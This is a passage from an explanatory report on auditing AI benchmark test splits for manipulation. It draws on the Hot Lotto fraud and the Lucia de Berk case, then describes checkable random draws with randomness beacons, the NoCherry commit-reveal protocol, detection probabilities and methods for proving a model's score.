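| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 14% | 14% |

If 1 split in 50 has a fault, manipulation is more likely than not when its prior probability exceeds about 1 in 240. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the prior is that high, so an auditor should publish the likelihood ratios and show the result for several priors. If the conclusion depends on which plausible prior is used, the auditor needs more evidence.

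### Evidence that separates manipulation from error

Several kinds of evidence can help, but they answer different questions:

| Evidence | What it helps to distinguish | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A working mechanism, such as a script that keeps the best of many seeds | Manipulation from chance, and often from error | The team was testing how much scores vary |
| Access at the right time | One suspect from another | The person was doing routine work |
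| Knowledge of what the draw would favour | A deliberate choice from an accident | The person learned it only after the draw |
| Benefit from the result | Manipulation from error, but weakly | A fault happened to help |
| Altered or missing records | Concealment from ordinary record-keeping | Scheduled deletion |
| Witnesses | Intent from carelessness, and one suspect from another | Faulty memory or a grudge |
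| A prediction confirmed on new data | One specific explanation from its rivals | The auditor adjusted the prediction afterwards |

A split that benefits the developer is only weak evidence of manipulation. If an accidental fault is equally likely to help or harm the developer, a favourable result is at most twice as probable under manipulation as under an accidental fault. If the auditor counted only shortages of hard questions when calculating how improbable the split was, the calculation already includes this factor of two, and the benefit adds no further evidence.

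What an insider knew before the draw can be much stronger evidence of manipulation than their control over the seed. An insider who could see neither the difficulty labels nor the model's answers would have had trouble choosing a favourable split, even with full control over the seed. If the insider had instead ranked all 1,000 questions by the model's score the evening before the draw, a favourable split would be harder to attribute to chance.

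Confirmed predictions are strong evidence for an explanation because false explanations usually predict wrongly. Suppose an auditor suspects that a team tries seeds 1 to 100 and keeps the best. The auditor can rerun three other splits by the same team with all 100 seeds, but must choose those splits before seeing the rankings. If the team chose seeds honestly from the same range, the probability that the published seed would give the highest score all three times is 1 in a million. A software fault would not explain that result either.

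Two medical cases from Green and colleagues show what such evidence can add to a statistical anomaly. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was on duty during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse was on duty for more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified in 1988 that the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 100 trillion. But nobody had seen her inject anyone, and a court had excluded her confession because the police had coerced it. The judge acquitted her, finding that the prosecution had at most placed her "at the scene of the offenses".

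Harold Shipman, an English doctor, also had an unusually high number of deaths among his patients, but a first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police then learned that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour. They found that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and changed their records to make them look ill. In 2000 a court convicted him of 15 murders. The altered records were especially strong evidence because neither chance nor poor care would explain them.

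### The Hot Lotto fraud

On 23 December 2010, a man in a hood bought a ticket for Hot Lotto, a game shared by several American states, at a convenience store in Des Moines, Iowa. The ticket won $16.5 million six days later, but nobody claimed the money for almost a year. According to FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, which reproduces the Iowa Supreme Court's judgment, a Canadian named Phillip Johnston then telephoned with the correct 15-digit security number. He said he had worn a suit when he bought the ticket, but that did not match the store's video. On 29 December 2011, just over an hour before the deadline, lawyers presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize. They would not name the buyer, the lottery refused to pay, and the trust withdrew its claim.

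The Iowa jackpot win looked suspicious because the ticket's owner preferred losing $16.5 million to revealing who had bought it. No one had calculated a p-value. A jackpot win is improbable for any one player, but with enough players somebody will win. Green and colleagues mention a California couple who won two lotteries in one day, at estimated odds of 1 in 26 trillion, yet people did not generally believe that those lotteries were fixed.

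In October 2014 investigators released the video. An employee of Maine's lottery identified the buyer as Eddie Tipton, mainly from his voice, and several of Tipton's colleagues later agreed. Tipton worked for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied number-picking computers to lotteries in 33 states. He had written the program that drew the Hot Lotto numbers, and the rules barred him from playing.

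By then the association had wiped the two computers in use in 2010, so the prosecutors had no altered software to show the jury. They relied on circumstantial evidence:

- Tipton had given talks on rootkits, hidden programs that change how a computer works, and had told a colleague he could install one that deletes itself.
- He had entered the draw room on 20 November 2010 to change the computers' clocks. That day the security camera recorded only about one second in every minute.
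- The buyer had chosen two sets of numbers. Vaitheswaran (2016), in *State of Iowa vs. Eddie Tipton*, explains that officials tossed a coin to decide which of two computers to use, so someone who could predict both would need two sets.
- Tipton said he had been in Houston on the day of the purchase. He also hid his friendship with Robert Rhodes, a Texan who had contacted Johnston about the ticket.

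None of this evidence was conclusive. Some witnesses misremembered the words on the recording, Tipton's relatives said that the man in the video was smaller, and people in the draw room had noticed nothing unusual. The ABA Journal reports that Tipton's lawyer called the tampering claim "just all speculation". In 2015 the jury nevertheless convicted Tipton of tampering with lottery equipment and of a fraudulent attempt to cash the ticket.

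The missing computers were weak evidence against Tipton. The judgment describes the wiping as routine, in which case it would have happened whether or not he was guilty. A lottery official later told The Gazette (*Iowa officials relieved as seven-year saga starting with suspicious Hot Lotto ends*, 2017) that Tipton had been wiping computers to destroy evidence, which would be much more incriminating if investigators could establish it.

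According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the state retired three of the association's generators in 2013 and kept them locked away. Analysts who examined them reported in January 2016 that a program file differed from the one the association had submitted for outside verification. On three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening, the altered file replaced the random process with a predictable one, so someone who knew the details could work out the numbers beforehand.

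Four past draws of Wisconsin's Megabucks game met these conditions. An analyst recreated them on the original machines and got the exact winning numbers all four times. Megabucks players choose six numbers from 49, which gives nearly 14 million combinations, so the odds of matching all four draws by luck are about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸. An ordinary fault would not explain code that activated only on particular dates. One of the three dates was 29 December, the day the Iowa ticket won, although the file came from another state's computer.

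Rhodes, who won a $2 million jackpot in the Megabucks draw of 29 December 2007, had already told investigators that Tipton gave him index cards with numbers for that draw. He was cooperating with prosecutors and had a reason to please them, but he had claimed the jackpot under his own name. His account also explained how someone outside the lottery could have won a rigged draw.

The prosecutors in Iowa probably identified the right man but were mistaken about his method. They told the jury that Tipton had tampered with the computers in November 2010. But Rhodes said Tipton had put the altered code into software the association copied to other machines, and the rigged wins began in 2005. The clock change and the faulty camera may have had nothing to do with the fraud. An auditor who has not found the mechanism should make clear that any explanation of it is a theory.

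The generators had passed certification because the reviewers approved different code from the code that later ran. NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* reports that the unauthorised code went in after a security firm had verified the machine, and Schneier on Security's *Hacking Lottery Machines* (2016) singles out that detail. In Rhodes's more elaborate account, Tipton substituted his own file while an outside auditor watched by video, and the file had the same size and checksum (a short number used to detect changes) as the approved one. The association checked a digital signature at each draw but did nothing more thorough. A modern cryptographic hash, computed by someone other than Tipton, would have exposed the substitution.

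Tests of the output were unlikely to detect the code. Megabucks held two draws a week, or about 314 between the first and last of the four rigged draws, and the other 310 or so were normal. Even the rigged draws produced ordinary-looking numbers. Simulating a few years of scheduled draws twice would have been a better test, because the predictable draws should have come out the same both times.

Later examinations may also have missed tampering. Tipton's lawyers wanted to tell the jury that computers used in 2011 and 2012 showed no sign of tampering, but the courts ruled this evidence irrelevant. The Associated Press' *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam* lists a November 2011 Hot Lotto draw among the games he fixed.

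In June 2017, the Iowa Supreme Court dismissed Tipton's tampering conviction because the investigation had taken too long. It sent the other charge back for a new trial, but held that the circumstantial evidence was enough for a jury to convict. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* notes that he had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge. He admitted installing the code, received a sentence of up to 25 years and agreed to repay $2.2 million.

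### How statistics misled investigators in the Lucia de Berk case

In the Hot Lotto case, investigators had a suspicious claim, then a suspect, and finally a mechanism. A Dutch hospital began with suspicions about a nurse, Lucia de Berk, and a misleading calculation made them look like proof. In 2003 a court convicted her of four murders and three attempted murders of patients, and after an appeal the following year her murder convictions rose to seven. She received a life sentence before a court declared her innocent in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*).

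At the first trial, an expert put the probability of so many incidents during the nurse's shifts at 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital, without the correction that the Minecraft moderators made. The same multiplication would give about 1 in a million for a nurse who had worked in 20 hospitals and had an ordinary p-value of 0.5 in each.

Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* that the calculation also assumed every nurse was equally likely to experience an incident during a shift. This might be false for ordinary reasons. Green and colleagues describe a hospital where most deaths occurred in the morning, when most nurses were on duty. A conscientious nurse may also discover a death sooner, so that it goes on record during her shift rather than the next. De Berk had a reputation as an excellent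 nurse, and her promotion to harder work coincided with a decision to move babies with genetic defects onto her ward.

Allowing for differences between nurses changed the result greatly. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, calculated a probability of about 1 in 49 from the court expert's data. Green and colleagues report that it may have been as high as 1 in 25. At either probability, thousands of innocent nurses would experience a similar coincidence.

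Even these calculations depend on which incidents the investigators counted. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) reports that they counted incidents during de Berk's shifts but discarded other events that occurred during someone else's. The hospital began looking for earlier incidents after a child in her care died, when colleagues were already gossiping about her. If her presence helped make a death seem suspicious, the number of suspicious deaths in her presence was not independent evidence against her.

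The other evidence had the same problem. Investigators read diary entries about a "very great secret" and a "compulsion" as sinister, and relied on weak toxicology results for two patients. Corroborating evidence is useful only if it would look incriminating to someone who did not know the p-value.

An auditor can make the same mistakes. An engineer who makes nine out of ten of a team's splits will probably have made about nine out of ten of its odd ones, so the auditor has to compare rates, not totals. The auditor's judgements about individual items can also be biased. Suppose an auditor reviews 20 questions that a suspect removed from the pool and 20 that other people removed, and many of the removals are debatable. If the auditor is a little stricter with the suspect and calls 10 of the suspect's removals unjustified, against 4 of the others, the one-sided p-value is 0.048, even if the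 suspect's decisions were just as good as the others'.

Green and colleagues recommend blinding, which means withholding information that an expert doesn't need for a particular judgement. They cite an experiment in which forensic pathologists reviewed a hypothetical case of a child's death. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. The experiment shows that such information can affect a supposedly separate judgement, although some commentators argued that the information was medically relevant. In an evaluation audit, the person who decides whether a question's removal was justified should not know who removed it or whether the question would have been in the test set.

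Green and colleagues also want investigators to consult a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer. The employer may prefer to blame one person rather than its own staffing or management. The cause may also be something nobody on site would think of. When deaths rose on an English ward for newborns, a statistician worked out when the increase had begun, and a doctor recognised that the hospital had changed its milk formula supplier on that date. An AI developer could similarly blame an engineer for a shortage that began with a change to a dataset or filter.

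### Four grades of conclusion

An auditor does not have to choose between fraud and a clean bill of health. The conclusion can be as strong as the evidence allows:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A result that is still improbable under the announced procedure after corrections for selection and repeated testing | Whether anything went wrong |
| Failed procedure | A specific departure from the procedure, such as an unreported second draw or a script that never shuffles | Whether anyone intended it |
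| Deliberate manipulation | A departure that someone made knowing what it would do to the result, with innocent explanations tested and rejected | Who did it |
| Person responsible | Evidence that links the act to one person and excludes others with the same access | What the consequences should be |

A procedure can fail without producing an anomalous result, and rerunning it can reveal unrecorded replacements even when the p-value is unremarkable. PREDIMED had both an anomaly and a failed procedure. In Mochary v. Caputo, the draws were anomalous, but no mechanism was established. In the Dream case, somebody had certainly altered the game, but the intent remained in dispute.

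The auditor should report an anomaly's size as well as its p-value, as Green and colleagues advise for medical cases. In a very large test set, a shortage may be statistically significant but change the score by only a tenth of a point. An anomaly can still justify redrawing the split, because a doubtful score can be corrected even if no one is at fault.

An auditor can make a finding of deliberate manipulation without a confession. The Iowa court affirmed that circumstantial evidence alone can support a conviction if it is strong enough.

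### Hearing the accused party

Before publishing any of these conclusions, the auditor should give the developer and anyone else readers could identify a chance to reply. After securing copies of the records, the auditor should ask the people involved how they made the draw, before telling them what the records contain. The Iowa Lottery could reject Johnston's claim because he did not know what the buyer in the video looked like. Similarly, if an engineer recalls making a single draw, the auditor can compare that account with the logs.

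Holding evidence back can also weaken a case, however. Investigators in Iowa kept the video from the public for almost three years after Johnston's claim, partly to expose false claims, and the delay contributed to the loss of the tampering conviction. Once the auditor has the first accounts, they should give the accused party the full case rather than a summary: the files, the code, the calculations and the assumptions behind the priors. The party may need to rerun the analysis to find a mistake in it, and should have enough time to consult a statistician.

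The auditor then tests whatever explanation the team gives. If the team claims a sorting error, the auditor can check it with a rerun. If the team says the discarded splits were a study of how much scores vary, there should be a plan, results or messages from before the publication.

An auditor should not treat a party's failure to explain a result as an admission. The judges asked de Berk whether her workload, competence or night shifts could account for the deaths, and she could not suggest anything that helped her. Independent experts later found many possible causes. The auditor therefore has to look for innocent explanations even if the accused party has none, and should publish that party's reply with the finding. If the tests do not rule out an innocent explanation, the auditor can still report that the procedure failed but should not call the failure deliberate.

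## Setting up a draw that outsiders can check

Manipulation is hard to prove largely because the insider had a choice of outcomes and may have had innocent reasons for choosing one. An evaluator can remove most of that choice in advance by running the draw in an order that outsiders can check. An auditor then only has to check whether the evaluator followed the steps, and seldom needs to ask why someone picked a particular seed.

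### The order of the steps

In the running example, an evaluator who wants to draw 200 test questions from a pool of 1,000 would proceed as follows:

1. Fix the pool. The evaluator settles all exclusions and numbers the questions.
2. Publish a commitment to the pool, together with the rule for the draw. A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint, such as a hash, that fixes data without revealing it.
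3. Wait for a public random value that did not exist when the commitment appeared.
4. Compute the selection from that value by the published rule.
5. Reveal the selected questions, so that others can compare them with the commitment.

The list and the rule have to be fixed before the random value is known, because otherwise an insider can reorder the list or change the rule until the draw suits them.

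NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a guide from the US standards agency, gives a simple formula for the seed:

seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

S is the published statement that describes the draw, R is the public random value, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. R makes the seed unpredictable. S ties the seed to one particular draw, so two evaluators who use the same R will get unrelated selections.

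Including S also creates a risk, because any change to the statement, even an extra space, produces a completely new draw. An insider who can publish S late, or publish several versions, can search through statements as easily as through seeds. Outsiders therefore need evidence that the statement existed before R and that there was only one.

### From lottery numbers to randomness beacons

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, draws ten voting members of a committee each year from about 100 volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) explains how anyone can check the draw. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the exact algorithm, and the future lotteries or other events that will supply the random numbers. The algorithm joins those numbers into a string and computes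 a series of hashes from it. In an example with 25 volunteers, it divides the first hash by 25 and adds one to the remainder, which gives position 17. It then divides the second hash by 24, because one volunteer has already been drawn, and so on.

Some of Eastlake's advice comes from draws that went wrong. Stock prices turned out to be a poor source of random numbers, because exchanges suspend trading and change how they round figures. If the organiser combines several sources, the last one should supply a lot of the randomness. Otherwise someone with slight influence over it could work out every remaining outcome and push for a favourable one.

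If a volunteer turns out to be ineligible after the list is public, Eastlake advises the organiser to leave the name in place and skip it if it is drawn, because deleting it would shorten the list and could change every selection. An evaluator who finds a broken question after publishing the commitment can likewise leave it in the list and, if it is drawn, replace it with the 201st question in the computed order.

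Election officials often use dice. *A "Sum of Square Roots" (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits* (Rivest, 2008) proposes rolling 15 dice in public to get a 15-digit seed. A formula turns the seed and each precinct's number into a value between 0 and 1. In a 5 per cent audit, officials check every precinct with a value of 0.05 or less. Colorado officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes a video of the meeting, along with each county's list of ballots and the hashes of the files. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) describes a similar ceremony in which 20 participants each got a chance to roll a die.

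The number of dice matters because a small seed gives an attacker an advantage, as Rescorla (2009) warns in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*. Suppose officials roll three ten-sided dice and use the result as the seed to select 100 of 1,000 positions. An insider can compute all 1,000 possible samples beforehand and hide a bad item in the position that appears least often in them. This lowers the item's chance of selection from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

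The same problem can arise when people distrust those who roll the dice. *Procedure*, an account of the 2008 election audit in Boulder County, Colorado, describes five participants who each rolled three ten-sided dice in private. Even an observer who trusted only one of them would know that part of the seed was random. But if the other four had colluded, they would have known 12 of the 15 digits in advance, leaving only 1,000 possible seeds.

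A randomness beacon avoids the need for a ceremony. It is a public service that publishes random values on a schedule, and nobody should be able to predict them. Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, credit Ronald Rivest with prompting NIST to create one by pointing out that it would be useful for auditing voting machines. NIST began the project in 2011 and put a prototype online in 2013. In the second version of the format, each value has 512 bits and comes with a signature and a link to the previous value, so the operator cannot change past values unnoticed.

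Users still have to trust the operator not to predict or choose the values. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, report that some people distrust NIST's beacon because the agency once standardised a random number generator that very likely had a US National Security Agency backdoor. One solution is to combine two beacons. In the format that Kelsey and colleagues describe, each beacon publishes the hash of a secret number and reveals the number with its next value. The seed depends on the secret numbers from both beacons, so it is unpredictable if either operator is honest. However, a dishonest operator could wait for the honest beacon's number and then withhold its own, which would void the draw. The statement should therefore specify what happens after a failure, and outsiders should be suspicious of repeated failures.

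Kroll and colleagues combined commitments and public randomness to make automated government decisions accountable. Their example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The lottery program seemed to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Publishing the applications would have violated the applicants' privacy. Kroll and colleagues proposed that the State Department publish commitments to its program and the applications, get a seed from a source it does not control, and prove that the announced winners follow from the program, the applications and the seed. They also pointed out that the department could still add fictitious applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked.

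### Writing the statement

Kelsey and colleagues advise specifying everything about the use of the random value in advance. For the running example, the statement might contain:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Pool | The hash of a file with all 1,000 questions in their final order |
| Random value | NIST's beacon at 12:00 UTC on 1 March 2027 |
| Seed | The hash of this statement followed by the beacon value |
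| Program | The hash of the selection program |
| Meaning of the output | The first 200 positions form the test set |
| Exceptions | If the beacon emits nothing at 12:00, use its next value. If a question is unusable, take the next one in the computed order |

The exact time matters because a beacon that emits a value every minute gives an insider who can name the time afterwards 1,440 draws a day to choose from. If the evaluator cannot publish the statement in advance, Kelsey and colleagues recommend using noon, preferably on the first of the month, and explaining any other choice. This limits the insider's options, but publishing the statement in advance is much better.

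The statement must also be unambiguous. In one of Kelsey and colleagues' examples, the statement refers to noon on 22 February 2019, but the formula uses the value from 4 July 2018. In a real draw, a slip like this would let the evaluator argue for either of two results.

### How NoCherry works

An evaluator can easily prove when a statement appeared by publishing it in a newspaper or another place with a reliable date. Proving that there was only one statement is harder, especially if the pool is private. NoCherry, which Karamuk and colleagues presented in November 2026, addresses both problems. It lets the holder of a private dataset show auditors a sample that the holder could not have picked.

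NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* notes that public randomness alone is enough when the holder cannot swap the selected item, such as a blood sample from a particular athlete. It is also enough for a benchmark if outsiders already have copies of all the questions. Private questions need more than public randomness, because the holder could rewrite a question after learning that the auditors will see it.

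Suppose a data holder has 1,000 private questions and has agreed to reveal 10 per cent of them:

1. The holder computes a hash of each question, adds a secret random string called a salt, and hashes the result again. Without the salt, someone who suspected that a particular question was in the pool could hash it and look for it in the list.
2. The holder puts the 1,000 salted hashes into a list and adds the share to reveal, the name of the audit and the number of the beacon's current round, which is called the anchor round. The holder then signs all of this. The signed document is the commitment.
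3. The holder sends the commitment to several registration servers at once. Independent organisations run these servers, which record when the commitment arrives but never see the contents of unrevealed questions.
4. Everyone waits for the beacon value two rounds after the anchor round.
5. Each server computes the selection from that value and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains the commitment, its arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected items.
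6. The holder reveals the 100 selected questions and their salts.

The random values come from a drand beacon run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. It emits a value every three seconds. A minimum number of its operators must cooperate to produce each value, and only one value is valid for each round. If fewer than that number collude, they cannot predict or choose the value.

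With an anchor round, every server either uses the same beacon round or refuses the commitment. If each server instead used the next beacon value after the commitment arrived, a small network delay could make two servers use different values and select different questions. The holder could then pick the better sample.

Suppose the anchor round begins at 12:00:00 and the selection round at 12:00:06. A server accepts the commitment only if it arrives before 12:00:05 by the server's own clock. The remaining second allows for a slow server clock. A server that receives the commitment late must refuse it, because moving it to another round would bring back the original problem. The holder has between two and five seconds to reach every server, depending on how far into the anchor round they sign.

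To select exactly 100 questions, NoCherry makes a seed from the beacon value and the commitment, then uses it to shuffle the list. It specifies its own short method for generating random numbers with a standard hash function. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, an early draft, explains that Python's and JavaScript's built-in generators use different algorithms, so they cannot produce the same numbers from the same seed. A fixed method also avoids the changes between software versions that make ordinary splits difficult to rerun.

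### What the auditor checks

With the receipts and the revealed questions, anyone can check the draw on their own computer, even if the servers have since shut down. The auditor confirms that:

1. the holder's signature on the commitment is valid, and so is each server's signature on its receipt;
2. the beacon value is authentic for the stated round;
3. the selection round is two rounds after the anchor, and every required server registered the commitment before that round began;
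4. recomputing the selection gives exactly the items on the receipt;
5. the holder signed the list of revealed questions, and that list refers to this commitment;
6. each revealed question and its salt produce the corresponding hash in the commitment;
7. no selected question is missing.

Karamuk and colleagues advise counting a missing question as failed. Otherwise, the holder could choose the sample by leaving out embarrassing questions.

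These checks rely on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What a cheat could do if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hash function is secure | Replace a question after the draw |
| Nobody can forge the signatures | Invent a commitment or a receipt |
| Too few beacon operators collude to produce a value on their own | Learn the value early and reorder the list to suit it |
| At least one required server reports the arrival time correctly | Register the commitment after the value is public |

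The auditor has to choose the required servers in advance and demand a receipt from each, so that the holder would need the help of all of them to backdate a commitment. The early specification treated a commitment as valid if any single server had recorded it, so one dishonest server would have been enough to backdate it. Even in the final version, Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about arrival times is close to what one would like the protocol to prove.

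### What the tests measured

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule with three servers on a local network and the live beacon, delaying delivery of the commitment to some of the servers. Without an anchor, the servers chose different rounds in 19 of 60 trials when the last server received the commitment one second after the first, and in all 60 when the gap was three seconds. Across all the delays, they chose different rounds in 211 trials, 208 of which produced different samples.

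With an anchor, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the correct round. The acceptance rate was low partly because two-thirds of the trials included a deliberately added delay of one to six seconds. Without that delay, the servers accepted 97 per cent of submissions when the holder's software used its own clock to help find the current round. They accepted 70 per cent when it relied on a public relay, because the relay's latest round was often out of date.

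The process requires little computation. Committing to 100,000 items took 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and checking a receipt for a sample of fixed size took 0.12 seconds. The commitment takes up about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes in total.

These results show that the anchor rule works as intended under controlled delays. Karamuk and colleagues did not measure delays over the wider internet or clocks that drift apart. Their timing experiments also used an earlier version of the data format. They plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark run by several institutions but have no results from it yet.

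### How likely a sample is to find a bad item

Suppose k of n items are bad, for instance because their answer keys are wrong, and the auditor inspects m items drawn at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad item is

P = 1 − C(n−k, m)/C(n, m)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good questions. With 1,000 questions, 10 of them bad, and a sample of 100, it is 0.35, so the auditor has a 65 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad question.

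| Bad questions among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent |
| 5 | 41 per cent |
| 10 | 65 per cent |
| 50 | over 99 per cent |

A sample can reliably reveal widespread problems but will often miss a few bad items. If 29 or more of the 1,000 questions were bad, a sample of 100 would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time. So a clean sample is fairly strong evidence that fewer than 29 are bad, but only weak evidence against there being five. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 10 bad questions, the auditor would have to inspect 258.

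The share inspected matters much more than the size of the pool. If 10 questions are bad, a 10 per cent sample has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the pool holds 1,000 questions or 10,000. The agreement between the auditor and the holder should therefore fix the share to be inspected, not the number. If it fixes the sample at 100 questions, the holder can add 9,000 sound questions to a pool of 1,000 and reduce that chance to about 10 per cent.

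NoCherry can also select each item separately, which suits a holder who adds questions over time. If each item has probability p of selection, the chance of selecting at least one of k bad items is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The two methods give similar results for large pools but can differ for small ones. With 100 items, half of them bad, and a selection rate of 1 per cent, drawing one item gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a bad one. Selecting items separately finds a bad one only 39.5 per cent of the time, mainly because about 37 per cent of draws select nothing.

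### Hidden redraws

The formula assumes the holder makes a single draw. But a holder could prepare several commitments to the same questions, each with different salts, and register them all before the beacon value appears. Each commitment produces a separate sample, so the holder can show the auditor one without bad questions and never mention the others. The anchor round doesn't prevent this, because all the commitments can have the same anchor.

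If a single sample contains a bad question with probability P, the holder escapes with probability 1 − P^g after g attempts, because the holder fails only if every sample contains one.

| Attempts | Chance of escape with 10 bad questions | Chance of escape with 50 bad questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| 2 | 57 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 5 | 88 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 20 | over 99 per cent | 9 per cent |
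| 100 | over 99 per cent | 36 per cent |

As with a seed search, a few attempts bring most of the gain if the problem is small. Even a holder with 50 bad questions has a reasonable chance of succeeding after 100 attempts, and a program could register that many within seconds.

Hidden redraws also weaken the threat of punishment. Karamuk and colleagues consider a holder who cares only about the average gain or loss. If the auditor catches a single bad item 10 per cent of the time, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain to make cheating unprofitable. With five hidden attempts, the probability of being caught falls to 1 in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

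### One name for each audit

NoCherry prevents hidden redraws by giving each audit a name. Before the draw, the auditor fixes the holder's public key, a title and a sequence number (for example, "benchmark quality, number 1"), and the list of required servers. An honest server registers only one commitment under each name and keeps the name reserved even after deleting the commitment.

The auditor accepts a sample only if all the required servers issued receipts for the same commitment. If one server is honest, at most one commitment can get a full set of receipts, even if every other server is helping the holder. If the holder sends different commitments to different honest servers, none of them will get a full set.

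The holder could still abandon a bad draw, blame a server and ask to start again under a new name, so the auditor shouldn't rely on the holder's account. After the draw, the auditor asks each server for its signed list of registered names and the commitment under the agreed name. There are four possible results:

| What the servers report | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| One commitment with the holder's signature, and the holder supplies all the receipts and questions | Accepts the sample |
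| One commitment with the holder's signature, but receipts or questions are missing | Declares the audit failed |
| Two different commitments under the same name, both with the holder's signature | Declares the audit failed |
| All the servers answer and none lists the name | Allows a new draw under a new name |

An entry counts only if the holder signed the commitment, so a dishonest server can't invent one to discredit the holder. The auditor has to ask for the commitments before the servers delete them, which the early specification allows after a month by default.

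The rule is strict, because a real fault at one server also fails the audit. In Karamuk and colleagues' tests without the extra delay, 14 of 140 commitments anchored with the help of the holder's clock failed to reach all three servers in time. All 14 failures occurred when the artificial gap between servers was at least 2.5 seconds. A later selection round can reduce this risk because it leaves more time for delivery. If an audit fails, the auditor should report a failed procedure and not assume that the holder cheated.

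### What a checkable draw leaves open

Even a perfect draw cannot show that the committed pool is complete, or that the holder tested the model on the same questions. To check these things, the auditor needs evidence from outside the draw, such as the number of questions in earlier releases, invoices from the people who wrote them, or the model's saved answers. If the model answered 1,100 questions and the commitment lists 1,000, the holder has to explain the difference. Election auditors similarly use a separate compliance audit to check that the ballots are complete.

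The name rule does not limit how many identities a holder has. Anyone can create signing keys for free, so a company could register the same questions under several keys and present only one registration. In Karamuk and colleagues' planned benchmark, each invited institution will run one server and have one accountable identity. Elsewhere, the auditor has to establish who controls each key, for example by agreeing on the key in a contract with the developer.

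The detection formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a bad question when they see one. If they notice only half of the faults, the chance of finding at least one of 10 bad questions in a sample of 100 falls from 65 to about 40 per cent. For example, a random sample of 10 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, but this would have helped only if the reviewers had spotted the fault.

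Repeated audits also use up a private pool. If each audit reveals a random 10 per cent of the same questions, five audits reveal about 41 per cent of them and ten reveal about 65 per cent. The holder can replace the revealed questions, but then needs a new commitment, and scores from before and after the change are harder to compare.

### Proofs about the model's score

NoCherry helps an auditor judge the questions, but it does not show whether the developer ran the model fairly or calculated its score correctly. Several other methods address the score.

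In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor can check a claimed average score with help from the model's owner, whom the auditor does not trust. Their simplest method is a form of spot-checking. Suppose an auditor selects 2,000 questions, and the owner reports whether the model answered each one correctly. If the reports match the claimed average but the true average on these questions is five percentage points lower, at least 100 of the reports must be false. An auditor who checks 60 reports at random then has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

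To detect a gap of g between the claimed and true averages, the owner has to evaluate about 1/g² questions, but the auditor only about 1/g, ignoring constant factors. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the owner's work but only doubles the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot do fundamentally better. The auditor still has to collect about 1/g² questions if they come from the real world, such as recorded conversations, and can avoid this only if a program generates the questions from random inputs that the auditor and the owner share.

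The method also has to allow for honest disagreement about how to mark an answer. Couteau and colleagues show that their protocol works if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the auditor and the owner disagree on 3 per cent of answers, for example, the auditor cannot reliably detect a gap of six points or less. The proof assumes that the owner does not change the model during the process and has not seen the questions beforehand. Karamuk and colleagues note that Couteau and colleagues report no implementation.

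A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Kroll and colleagues describe how a decision-maker can publish commitments to a rule, its inputs and its result, then prove that applying the rule to the inputs gives that result. A developer could use the same technique to prove that a particular model achieved a particular score on a private test set, without revealing either the model or the test set. The proof makes sampling unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the questions or answer keys are any good. Karamuk and colleagues say it requires far more computation than their method. The developer also still has to commit to the data before the audit.

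TRUCE, a 2024 system that Karamuk and colleagues compare with their own, keeps test questions private while a model answers them. It uses either trusted hardware, which protects data even from the owner of the machine, or a joint calculation in which no participant sees all the data. An auditor can check the quality of the questions by requesting a sample, but the auditor picks the sample with their own random numbers, so other people cannot verify that it was random.

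| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | What outsiders still have to trust or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoCherry | The auditor saw a random sample of the committed questions | Reviewing the sample and losing its secrecy | The beacon, one required server, the pool and the reviewers |
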